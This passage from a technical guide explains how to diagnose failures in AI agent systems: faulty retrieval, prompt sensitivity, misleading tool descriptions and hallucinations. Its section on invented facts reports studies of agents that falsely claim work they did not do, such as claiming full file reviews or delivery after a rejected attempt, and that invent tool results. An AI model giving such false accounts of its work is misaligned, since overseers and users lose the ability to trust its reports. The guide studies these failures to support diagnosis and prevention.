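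The test is limited because a model may ignore the supplied passage and answer correctly from memory. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) gave 12 search systems documents containing deliberate factual errors. The systems, which ran on GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and small open models, still answered many HotpotQA questions correctly from what the models had learned in training. The second step reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a model's answers vary between runs.

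Replacing the documents also makes two changes at once, adding the correct passage and removing the distracting ones. To separate their effects, the investigator can add the passage and leave the original documents in place. If the answer is then wrong again, the missing passage was only part of the problem.

Even a clear result does not identify the root cause. Retrieval may have failed because the planner sent the searcher a badly worded question. The test also requires someone to know what the correct evidence is, which may be impossible in open-ended research.

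### Finding the faulty search in a chain

A retrieval fault is harder to locate when the agent searches several times, because each result affects the next query. *When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, August 2026) introduces AgenticRAG-FP, a benchmark that tests whether diagnosis methods can find the search that went wrong. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from retrieved text. The benchmark introduces a known fault at a chosen hop (one search and its results) in a single agent's run. The agent then continues from there with new queries and searches. If its final answer is wrong, each method has to identify the faulty hop.

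In the first experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered three-hop questions from MuSiQue. The faults were empty results, irrelevant documents, an added false claim or outdated evidence. The agent recovered from more than 80% of them, which left 100 failed runs. The table gives the share of these runs in which each method identified the right hop.

| Method | Fault at hop 1 (43 runs) | Hop 2 (36 runs) | Hop 3 (21 runs) |
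|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Judge model | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Frozen-hop repair | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Always blame hop 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The coverage method counts how many words of the correct final answer appear in each hop's documents and attributes the failure to the first hop with too few. But the first search for a three-hop question usually looks up an intermediate fact, so its documents lack the final answer even when nothing is wrong. The method selected hop 1 in 96 of the 100 failures. Its score of 0.91 reflects this bias, and always selecting hop 1 without reading the trace would have scored higher. For the same reason, the zeros do not show that the later faults had become untraceable.

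The second experiment, run with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, changed a single fact in otherwise relevant documents. One question asks for the president of the new country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with the country where Satyo Husodo was born. In the original run, the agent's first search established that Husodo was born in Indonesia, the second identified the new country as East Timor, and the third found the dataset's correct answer, Francisco Guterres. The researchers then replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the results of the second search. The agent carried on and replied that the president's name was not provided.

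Pothuru and colleagues label this outcome "derailed", meaning that the answer is wrong but does not contain the false value. They would have labelled it "absorbed" if the agent had named Chris Harrison, and "resisted" if it had recovered and named Guterres. Across 527 such faults, the agents resisted 350, absorbed 60 and were derailed by 117. Searching the answers for the false value would therefore have missed about two thirds of the wrong ones.

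The two repair methods both rerun the search at one hop on clean documents, starting with hop 1, and blame the first hop whose repair makes the answer right. Frozen-hop repair keeps all the other results as they were. Suffix regeneration lets the agent redo everything after the repaired hop. For the 51 failures with a changed fact at hop 2, the methods named the right hop at these rates:

| Method | Share correct |
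|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.00 |
| Judge model | 0.49 |
| Frozen-hop repair | 0.59 |
| Suffix regeneration | 0.14 |

The difference between the judge and frozen-hop repair is not statistically significant. Suffix regeneration probably did badly because rerunning from hop 1 also replaces the faulty results at hop 2, so the answer comes out right and the method attributes the failure to hop 1. In the Husodo run, suffix regeneration and coverage both pointed to hop 1, the judge pointed to hop 3, and only frozen-hop repair pointed to hop 2.

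All four methods received the correct answer, which an investigator may not have. The conditions also favoured the agents, because the false fact appeared only in the results of one search, not in the document collection itself. A second search could therefore correct the mistake, but it could not if the collection were out of date.

### Repairing a run with Doctor-RAG

*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses a failed run and repairs it from the first mistake onward. Pothuru and colleagues adapted their coverage method from this system, but the original uses a trained language model to judge whether the evidence was sufficient, so the poor coverage scores do not apply to it.

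The diagnosis model first checks whether the answer was right but in the wrong form. If not, it asks whether the agent had enough evidence and, if evidence was missing, whether the query was sound. Each diagnosis leads to a different repair:

| Diagnosis | Repair | Runs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the wrong form | Rewrite the answer | 39.5% |
| Enough evidence, wrong reasoning | Reason again from the same documents | 24.1% |
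| Sound query, evidence not found | Reword the query and fetch more documents | 17.1% |
| Misdirected query | Make a new plan and search again | 13.1% |

Jiao and colleagues tested Doctor-RAG on single agents running on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. With a standard search agent on Qwen3-8B, Doctor-RAG repaired 21.8% of the failed runs, while restarting from scratch repaired 12.2%. On HotpotQA, it also took less than half as long as restarting because it kept the steps before the first mistake.

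Doctor-RAG repaired runs more often when its diagnosis matched the reference label (22.1%) than when it did not (10.5%). The two matched 81.3% of the time, but the labels came from Qwen3.5-Plus, the larger model whose diagnoses Doctor-RAG had learned to imitate, so this figure does not show how often the diagnoses were correct. Agreement was lowest for misdirected queries, at 62.0%, because they are hard to distinguish from sound queries that found nothing.

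Rewriting the answer is the most successful repair, and it applies to runs that already had the right answer and failed only because the scoring required an exact match. When evidence was missing, more than four in five runs were still wrong after repair.

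## Checking the instructions: sensitivity to prompts and tool descriptions

An agent with the right evidence can still fail if its instructions are faulty, so an investigator who has ruled out retrieval errors checks the instructions next. The agent may interpret an ambiguous instruction in a way its author did not intend, or correctly follow a clear instruction that specifies the wrong task. Even when an instruction is clear and correct, rewording it without changing its meaning can change the results, an effect called prompt sensitivity.

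Any of these problems could have produced the wrong figure for Veldra:

| Problem | Planner's message to the searcher | Searcher's response | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | "Find Veldra's latest annual revenue" | Reports 2024, the latest year it finds | Name the year |
| Wrong | "Find Veldra's revenue for 2024" | Reports 2024, as asked | Correct the year |
| Sensitive wording | "Find Veldra's total revenue for FY25" | Reports 2024 more often than when the message spells out "financial year 2025" | Use the more reliable wording |

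In the original run, the planner's message to the searcher was sound, but its message to the checker was wrong because it covered only the conversion.

A careful reader can often find ambiguous or wrong instructions without running anything. An instruction is ambiguous if two quite different results would both satisfy it, and wrong if an agent could follow it exactly and still fail the task. Reading can't reveal prompt sensitivity, where two wordings with the same meaning produce different results. The investigator has to run each wording several times, because a model's results also vary when the prompt stays the same.

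### How researchers measure prompt sensitivity

In the best-known early study, from 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied formatting details such as separators, spaces and capital letters in prompts that included a few worked examples. The accuracy of Llama 2 13B changed by up to 76 percentage points. This was an extreme case on a small model that is now several generations old.

A simple measure compares accuracy before and after rewording. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define an agent's prompt robustness as

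$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\ 1\right),$$

where $\text{Acc}_0$ is accuracy with the original prompts and $\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}$ is accuracy with paraphrases. They measure variation between identical runs separately. The ratio is easy to interpret, but gains and losses can cancel out. If rewording makes ten tasks fail and ten others succeed, the ratio is 1, even though the result of 20 tasks depended on the wording.

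Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, avoid this problem by following each question across many versions of its prompt. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly under wording $j$, and 0 if it does not. The variance of these scores splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}.$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ is large when some questions are consistently harder than others. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is large when the model's answers to the same question switch between right and wrong as the wording changes. Suppose a model answers two questions under four wordings each. If it always gets one right and the other wrong, its accuracy is 50%, $V_{\text{item}}$ is 0.25 and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is 0. If it gets each question right under two of the four wordings, its accuracy is still 50%, but $V_{\text{item}}$ is 0 and $V_{\text{prompt}}$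 is 0.25.

The October 2026 version of the study covers GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several open models. The table shows how many points of accuracy three of them lost on average across six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is for the most harmful change in its category.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
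| Padding, such as quotation marks or blank lines | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added text, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Prompt variation accounted for about half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so these shares include some chance variation and are upper limits. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Asking Claude to reason step by step made it more accurate, but the loss from word-level changes fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

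The paraphrase row matters most for a team of agents, because an orchestrator rewords its assignments in every run. The effect was almost zero for Claude but not for GPT-5, so a developer can't assume that one model's result holds for another. Even the low figures may understate the effect, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and its standardised language may have made some questions easier.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a partial explanation. A model converts a prompt into a long list of numbers and transforms the list in successive layers. If $\mathbf{h}_0$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$ are the lists for two prompts with the same meaning, the change in the log probability of the next token $y$ has an approximate upper limit:

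$$|\Delta \log \pi(y)| \lesssim \|\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0)\| \cdot \|\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0\|.$$

The first factor measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes, and the second measures the distance between the prompts. In Llama 3.2 3B, this distance grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last, so the limit was too loose to guarantee similar outputs. When Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at one layer, sensitivity fell, which suggests that the distance is part of the cause. Their largest model had four billion parameters. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models and found that larger models and models with instruction training were less sensitive. Worked examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity.

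### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Some of the measured sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. A rigid scoring program may look for "B" and reject a reply that gives the text of option B. If one prompt wording leads the model to reply with letters and another with full sentences, its score changes even though it chooses the same options.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates in *Flaw or Artifact?*. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when a judge model instead compared the meaning of each reply with the correct answer. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. Hua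 and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation.

The study's human check is more compatible with a real effect of the template. People graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict stayed the same for 73% of the questions, but at least one template changed it for the other 27%, even though the models ran in a setting meant to remove random variation. The averages were stable partly because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Stable averages are reassuring for someone ranking models, but less so for someone investigating a single wrong answer.

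Agent tasks provide a stricter test, because a program can check whether the agent made the right booking, however it phrased its reply. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) graded single agents this way on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% on the original requests to 88.1% on altered ones, and GPT-4o's fell to a similar level. Rigid scoring of text can't explain this drop, but rewording may not explain all of it, because the altered requests also contained irrelevant details and corrections partway through, which make a task harder.

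Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, changed the code that an agent had to repair but not its instructions. They rewrote each codebase so that it behaved exactly as before, for example by swapping the two branches of a condition. Single agents on four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, tried to fix the same bugs and were graded with the same tests. Success rates fell by up to 6.7 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Qwen 3.6-27B was among the most robust models in one harness and the most fragile in another. Changes of form can therefore affect real outcomes, but usually by only a few points, much less than the swings that rigid scoring produced.

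### AgentPerturb: altering what an agent reads

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, asked which of an agent's inputs does the most damage when something is wrong with it. Their October study altered information in four places: the user's request, the written procedure for the task, the context carried over from earlier work, and the tool contract, which lists the tools and explains how to call them. In each place they removed something, added something irrelevant or introduced an error, which gives 12 combinations. These are examples for a programming task:

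| | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | A required setting | An earlier request on another topic | The wrong version of the code to change |
| Procedure | A condition for approval | An obsolete review process | Merging the code before testing it |
| Carried-over context | An earlier error message | Discussion of an unrelated project | A setting attributed to the wrong module |
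| Tool contract | A required argument | Duplicate names for one operation | A tool name that the server doesn't recognise |

Many of these changes affect what the agent is told, so the study tests ambiguous and wrong instructions more than prompt sensitivity. One language model made the changes, and another checked that the goal stayed the same and that the agent could still reach it. For example, if a necessary fact was missing, the agent could ask a simulated user for it.

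Ten models each attempted 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which requires long sequences of tool calls in ordinary software. Each model ran every task once in its original form and once with each of the 12 alterations. Every agent worked alone and used the same harness. APEX-Agents gives partial credit, while Toolathlon counts only complete successes.

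| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, altered | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score of any model on APEX-Agents, but it lost 41 points when given a faulty instruction. GPT-5.6-Sol lost 5 and Claude Opus 5 lost 13. General ability doesn't explain the gap well, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores only one point higher than Flash on a broad capability index and lost less than 4. A developer who chose a model by its score on clean tasks could have picked the one that handles faulty instructions worst.

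The three models were much closer on Toolathlon, and the differences between them are weak evidence. With 25 tasks, one more success in the original runs would raise a score by four points, more than Claude's entire loss. The evidence for an overall decline is stronger, since all ten models did worse on both benchmarks.

The most harmful alteration depended on the type of work. In the five models with detailed results, changes to the procedure did the most damage on APEX-Agents, though several combinations were about equally harmful. On Toolathlon, missing information in the user's request did far more damage than any other alteration. An investigator could therefore start by checking the procedure in professional analysis, and by checking whether the request is complete in long tool-based tasks.

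One case from APEX-Agents shows how a missing item becomes a wrong answer. The agent had to calculate the value that an acquisition would add to the buyer. The correct method takes the buyer's valuation multiple (its value divided by its annual earnings), subtracts the multiple it pays for the target, and multiplies the result by the target's earnings:

$$(17.1 - 4.5) \times 466 = 5{,}871.6 \text{ million dollars}.$$

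Xu and colleagues deleted the 17.1 from the notes carried over from an earlier conversation. The figure still appeared twice in the slides available to the agent, and the request referred to the buyer's multiples. The agent searched the slides only for the earnings figure, calculated $4.5 \times 466$ and reported 2,097 million dollars, which is the price of the target, not the value the acquisition adds.

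This lack of suspicion was typical of the failures they examined. They read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had succeeded on the original task and failed on the altered one. In 27, the agent never wrote that anything might be wrong. In two, it briefly expressed doubt. In the other, it identified a problem, decided that it could not finish and stopped without asking the user. No agent suspected that its instructions, context or tools were faulty. The most common first mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps. Because the audit covered only failures of one model, it can't show how often an agent notices a problem and recovers. But an investigator shouldn't expect the trace to show that the agent noticed a faulty instruction.

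### Why a false tool description does more harm

A tool description is also an instruction. The model usually can't see the program behind a tool, so it relies on a name, a few sentences of explanation and a list of arguments. Xu and colleagues compared different changes to these texts in 67 runs of one model, Hunyuan-3-High:

| Change | Runs | Drop in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a tool's description | 19 | 21.1 points |
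| Remove a permitted option | 6 | 16.7 points |
| Remove a tool | 19 | 5.3 points |
| Add a tool that does not exist | 23 | 4.3 points |

An agent can see when a tool is missing from its list and look for another way, and it gets an error if it calls a tool that doesn't exist. A false description produces neither signal. According to one rewritten description, a file reader could open only certain types of file. The tool still worked on every type, but an agent that believed the description had no reason to try the others. This explanation is plausible, but the groups are small. The drops correspond to a net loss of four successes for rewritten descriptions and one for each of the other changes, so the exact ratio between them means little.

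A tool's name can also affect how well an agent performs. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed agents' actions but kept the descriptions and tasks the same. AgentLM-14b, an open model trained on recordings of agents at work, scored 61.2 in a simulated online shop with the familiar names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with meaningless symbols. Some agents with this kind of training kept trying the old names. Models without it were mostly stable, but GPT-5 mini fell from 36.2 to 1.3 in the same shop when the names were symbols. It is therefore worth testing a system after renaming a tool, even if the program behind the tool stays the same.

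The most direct way to check a tool's description is to use the tool and compare its behaviour with the text. In 2025, Anthropic had an agent do this by calling a faulty tool dozens of times. The agent rewrote the tool's description to help later agents avoid the same mistakes. Agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

### Instructions that agents write for each other

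A team has more instructions to check than a single agent. Each agent has its own prompt, and an orchestrator writes further prompts during the run. Those further prompts exist only in the trace, so a developer who reads only the prompt files will miss them. AgentPerturb tested agents working alone, so it can't show how a team copes with prompts written during the run.

An ambiguous instruction of this kind caused the duplicated work on the semiconductor shortage in Anthropic's 2025 research system. Each subagent followed a possible reading of the lead agent's short message, so none of them disobeyed it. The subagents could not coordinate with one another, and the lead agent could not correct them as they worked because it waited for all of them to finish.

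Anthropic fixed the problem by explaining in the lead agent's prompt how to delegate. It also added guidance on how many agents and tool calls to use, because early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. The guidance was one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple factual question, and two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison. But Anthropic warns that small changes to a lead agent can alter its subagents' behaviour unpredictably. A developer who changes the lead agent's prompt therefore has to test all the agents together.

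A clearer request from the user doesn't always solve the problem either. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev, the simulated software company, to write a version of Wordle, a game in which players guess a new five-letter word each day. The program chose its words from a fixed list, which the request had not ruled out. When they explicitly asked for a game without a fixed list, ChatDev produced one with a fixed list again, along with new errors.

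The second attempt shows that ambiguity in the user's request was not the only cause. Cemri and colleagues attribute the failure to how ChatDev is designed to interpret specifications, and clearer role instructions raised its success rate with the same user prompts and model. An investigator can narrow down the cause by following the requirement through the trace. If "no fixed word bank" is missing from the programmer agent's context, an earlier agent or the harness dropped it; otherwise, the programmer agent didn't follow it.

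### A prompt change that passed its tests

Developers can introduce a harmful instruction without noticing, even after weeks of testing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes such a case. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to its coding tool that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic's tests showed no loss of quality, and it released the change on April 16.

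Users were already complaining that Claude Code had become worse. Two earlier changes had caused other problems at different times for different groups of users, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests than before and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20.

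This instruction clearly asked for brevity, and its effect did not depend on its exact wording. Combined with other changes to the prompt, it made the code worse. The runs would not have shown an error message, and a single bad answer could not have proved that the instruction was responsible.

### Testing a suspected instruction

The test is a paired comparison, in which both versions of the instruction face the same tasks:

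1. Save the exact prompts from the failed run, including those that agents wrote, together with the tool descriptions and the model version.
2. Write two new versions of the suspected instruction. One rewords it and adds nothing. The other corrects or clarifies its content.
3. Keep everything else the same, and run all three versions several times on the same tasks. Alternate between them, so that a slow search engine or a changed web page affects all three.
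4. Grade the outcome, not the form of the reply.
5. Compare the success rates task by task, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

If only the clarified version does better, the problem was the instruction's content. If rewording alone changes the success rate, the agent is sensitive to the wording. If neither version helps, the cause may be elsewhere, or the instruction may not be reaching the agent that needs it.

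One run of each version proves little because, as Mahmud and colleagues point out, a success on one and a failure on the other may reflect only the agent's usual variation. Even ten runs of each may not be enough. For example, suppose the old wording succeeds 5 times out of 10 and the new wording 8 times. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 35% of the time.

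The number of runs depends mainly on the size of the effect. For two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the approximate number for each version is

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none.

| Change in success rate | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 30% to 80% | 12 |
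| 80% to 60% | 79 |
| 80% to 70% | 291 |
| 80% to 77% | about 2,900 |

The first row shows why Anthropic could begin testing its research system with only about 20 queries. Early in development, one change to a prompt can have an effect that large. The last row shows why a small loss of quality can go undetected through weeks of testing. The formula assumes that all runs are independent. Testing both versions on the same tasks usually reduces the number of runs needed, because differences in task difficulty no longer add noise to the comparison. The tasks also need to be varied, since a hundred runs of one question don't show how the system handles other questions.

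The developer can make such comparisons only by knowing which instructions each run used. Every prompt and tool description therefore needs a version number, and every trace needs to record the versions used. When the failure rate rises, the developer can then see which texts changed at about that time and restore the old ones. After the April failure, Anthropic decided to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately. It also built tools for reviewing prompt changes and plans to release riskier changes gradually. A new model needs the same tests even if no prompt has changed, because wording that worked with the old model may not work with the new one.

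## Checking for invented facts and false reports

An agent can make something up even when it has the right documents and clear instructions. A hallucination is a statement by a model that neither its evidence nor the facts support. In a chatbot's reply, it is usually a false statement about the world. An agent also acts, so it can make false statements about what it did or act on details it invented.

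An investigator can compare a statement with the world (a test of factuality) or with the material in the agent's context (a test of faithfulness), and the results can differ. Veldra's searcher faithfully reported a figure from a genuine document, but the final answer was wrong. An unfaithful statement can also be correct. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-agent system that had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The system couldn't get the data from the pages it opened. On a rerun, it reported that it had relied on general historical patterns and answered 30%, which the benchmark accepted.

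Agents can invent several kinds of thing, and each has its own record to check:

| Kind | Example in a run like Veldra's | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The searcher finds no report but replies with a revenue figure | The documents in its context |
| Invented source | The reply cites a web page that never existed | The pages opened during the run |
| Invented tool result | The code runner returns nothing, but the analyst reports a result from it | The recorded tool result |
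| Invented tool or argument | The analyst calls a currency tool that it doesn't have, or enters a date that nobody supplied | The tool list and the earlier context |
| False report of work | The checker says it compared the figure with the annual report, which it never opened | The recorded tool calls |

A call to a tool that doesn't exist normally produces an error, but a call with an invented argument may succeed. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a simulated user kept a hidden list of the details it had given the agent. If the agent filled in a value that was not yet on the list, the researchers counted it as invented. They tested only single agents, using two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-xLAM-2-8B. In a real run, the value could also have come from a tool result, so the investigator has to search the whole context.

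### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of $p$, so guessing always beats abstaining. If a wrong answer instead costs $c$ points, guessing pays only when

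$$p - (1-p)c > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and "I don't know" scores zero, a model gains on average from answering only when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want to add penalties like this to the leading benchmarks, not just create new tests for hallucination.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among the prominent benchmarks that give no credit for admitting uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two other explanations for hallucination. One is a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, though the proof reveals little about how often models hallucinate on ordinary inputs. The other is that models are trained on human ratings, and people tend to prefer responses that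 agree with them.

Training can also reward agents that make false reports. *EnvOpt* (2026) compares two training runs in which an agent had to deliver audio clips. In both, a tool rejected the first attempt. One agent apologised for the error, while the other claimed that it had delivered the clips. Both later delivered them by another route, and both received the full reward because the scoring program checked only the final state.

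The wording of an answer gives little warning that it is a guess. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models' direct answers to questions and found that 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but an agent that trusted every unhedged answer would still often be misled.

### A route that no service had calculated

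Luan and colleagues describe an invented tool result in SymFail, their collection of failed runs with human annotations. The run used Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator assigns work to specialised agents. Asked to find a distance, the system, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, presented a claim as if it came from a routing service, although it had received no routing result. The initial diagnosis of this failure differed from the experts'.

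Such a claim is hard to catch later. Suppose an agent writes "The hotel is 3.2 km from the station by road" without a routing result. Anyone who reads that agent's trace can see that nothing supports the number. But the next agent receives only the sentence, perhaps alongside a hotel price that did come from a search, and both look like established findings. If the next agent then recommends the hotel because it is close, its reasoning is sound and its context supports the recommendation.

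Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, print a complete trace of a similar failure in a multi-agent system for industrial maintenance. A user asked whether there were anomalies in the water flow of a cooling machine, Chiller 6, during one week:

1. A data agent downloaded the sensor history.
2. The same agent confirmed that the file included the water flow.
3. An analysis agent ran the anomaly detector, which returned an empty result.
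4. A summarising agent told the user that the system had detected anomalies.

The empty result was in the trace, but the final answer didn't mention it. Human reviewers found hallucinations in 153 of 224 runs of this system (68.3%), across six unnamed models. The study's definition of hallucination is broad and includes skipping a required step or doing another agent's job.

### How often research agents invent things

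*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source multi-agent systems that search the web and write reports with citations. It measured their citation recall, the share of claims that the cited sources support, on 20 research questions.

| System | Models | Citation recall | Hallucinations as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | A frontier model as orchestrator, a small open model as researcher | 58.7% | About 31% |
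| MS-Agent | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | 28.5% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | GPT-OSS-20B | 7.1% | 95% |

Low citation recall can result from poor citation of real information as well as from invented claims. Most of the errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were missing or incomplete citations for information the agents had received. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator, by contrast, often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

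Commercial research agents also cite pages that never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026) found that 13.3% of the web addresses cited by Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research were invented, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI Deep Research. Their combined rate was 10.7%, closer to Gemini's because Gemini cited almost three times as many addresses per question. Eight models with ordinary web search had a combined rate of 4.8%. These figures are for older products, so they may not hold for the research agents of late 2026.

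False reports of work are common even with newer models. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review every file in a collection. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool result. By this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap in its final response. This share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

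Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Requiring the use of subagents led to more complete reviews, but for each of the six models tested this way, at least 83% of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, so these rates don't apply to all agent work.

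### Benchmarks that locate hallucinations

Finding the step where a hallucination began is more useful than knowing only that the run contains one. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) tests whether models can find that step. The benchmark has 693 runs from seven agent systems, including the multi-agent systems Magentic-One and OWL. Most of the agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Human annotators marked the earliest step whose correction would have made the final answer right.

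Of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with a standard prompt, identifying the right step in 41.1% of the runs that contained hallucinations. GPT-5 improved from 32.7% to 42.7% when it read the trace one step at a time, but this used more than three times as many tokens. Mistakes in tool use were the hardest to locate, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score on them, at 19.4%.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (November 2026) introduced a larger benchmark, HaluCheck, in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*. They inserted errors into the plans, tool calls or readings of tool results in recorded agent runs. They then tested whether fourteen models could detect hallucinations in a run and find where they started. On the English runs, GPT-5.4 had the highest detection accuracy, 72.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at finding the first wrong step, at 76.2%. On the Chinese runs, most models detected hallucinations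 at about chance level.

The rise from about 41% to 76% doesn't show that models became much better at this. Five older models took both tests:

| Model | Correct step, AgentHallu | Correct step, HaluCheck (English) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.1% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.0% | 70.2% |

The tests differ in difficulty. AgentHallu left out runs on which four judge models agreed, which removed the easy cases. HaluCheck inserted its errors artificially and tested identification of the faulty step only on runs a model had already flagged. AgentHallu's natural errors are closer to what an investigator faces, although its selection of runs makes the task harder than average.

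### Matching claims to the record

The most direct check is to look for the evidence behind each claim. Hirsch and colleagues do this by working backwards from the final report:

1. Take one sentence and search everything its author agent received for passages that support it.
2. If the passages don't fully support the sentence, the agent invented at least part of it.
3. If they do, check that the passages have citations and that the sentence carries the necessary ones.
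4. If the sentence passes, repeat the check on the agent that wrote the supporting passage, until an error or an original document turns up.

This requires several model calls per sentence, and developers have to write code to extract each system's inputs. The judge model, GPT-5 mini, gave the same label as the human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences. Checking by hand is also slow, taking 8 to 12 minutes per trace according to Badave and colleagues.

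The method also stops at the first agent that fails the check. If one agent passes on an invented distance without a source and a second agent repeats it, the method attributes the error to the second agent for relying on uncited information. To find where the claim originated, an investigator has to keep tracing it back.

A simpler version works for tool results. Each agent attaches the identifier of a tool call to any result it reports, and the harness checks that the call exists and returned something. This would catch an invented route or anomaly, but not a misreading of a real result. Neither version can reveal that a source is wrong, or that the agent left out an important fact.

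### Opening the citations

A program can quickly test whether each cited address works and whether the agents opened that page during the run. A broken address may once have been real, because pages move or disappear. Of the addresses from OpenAI Deep Research, 10.1% did not work, but most of those were outdated, not invented. A web archive can help to tell outdated addresses from invented ones.

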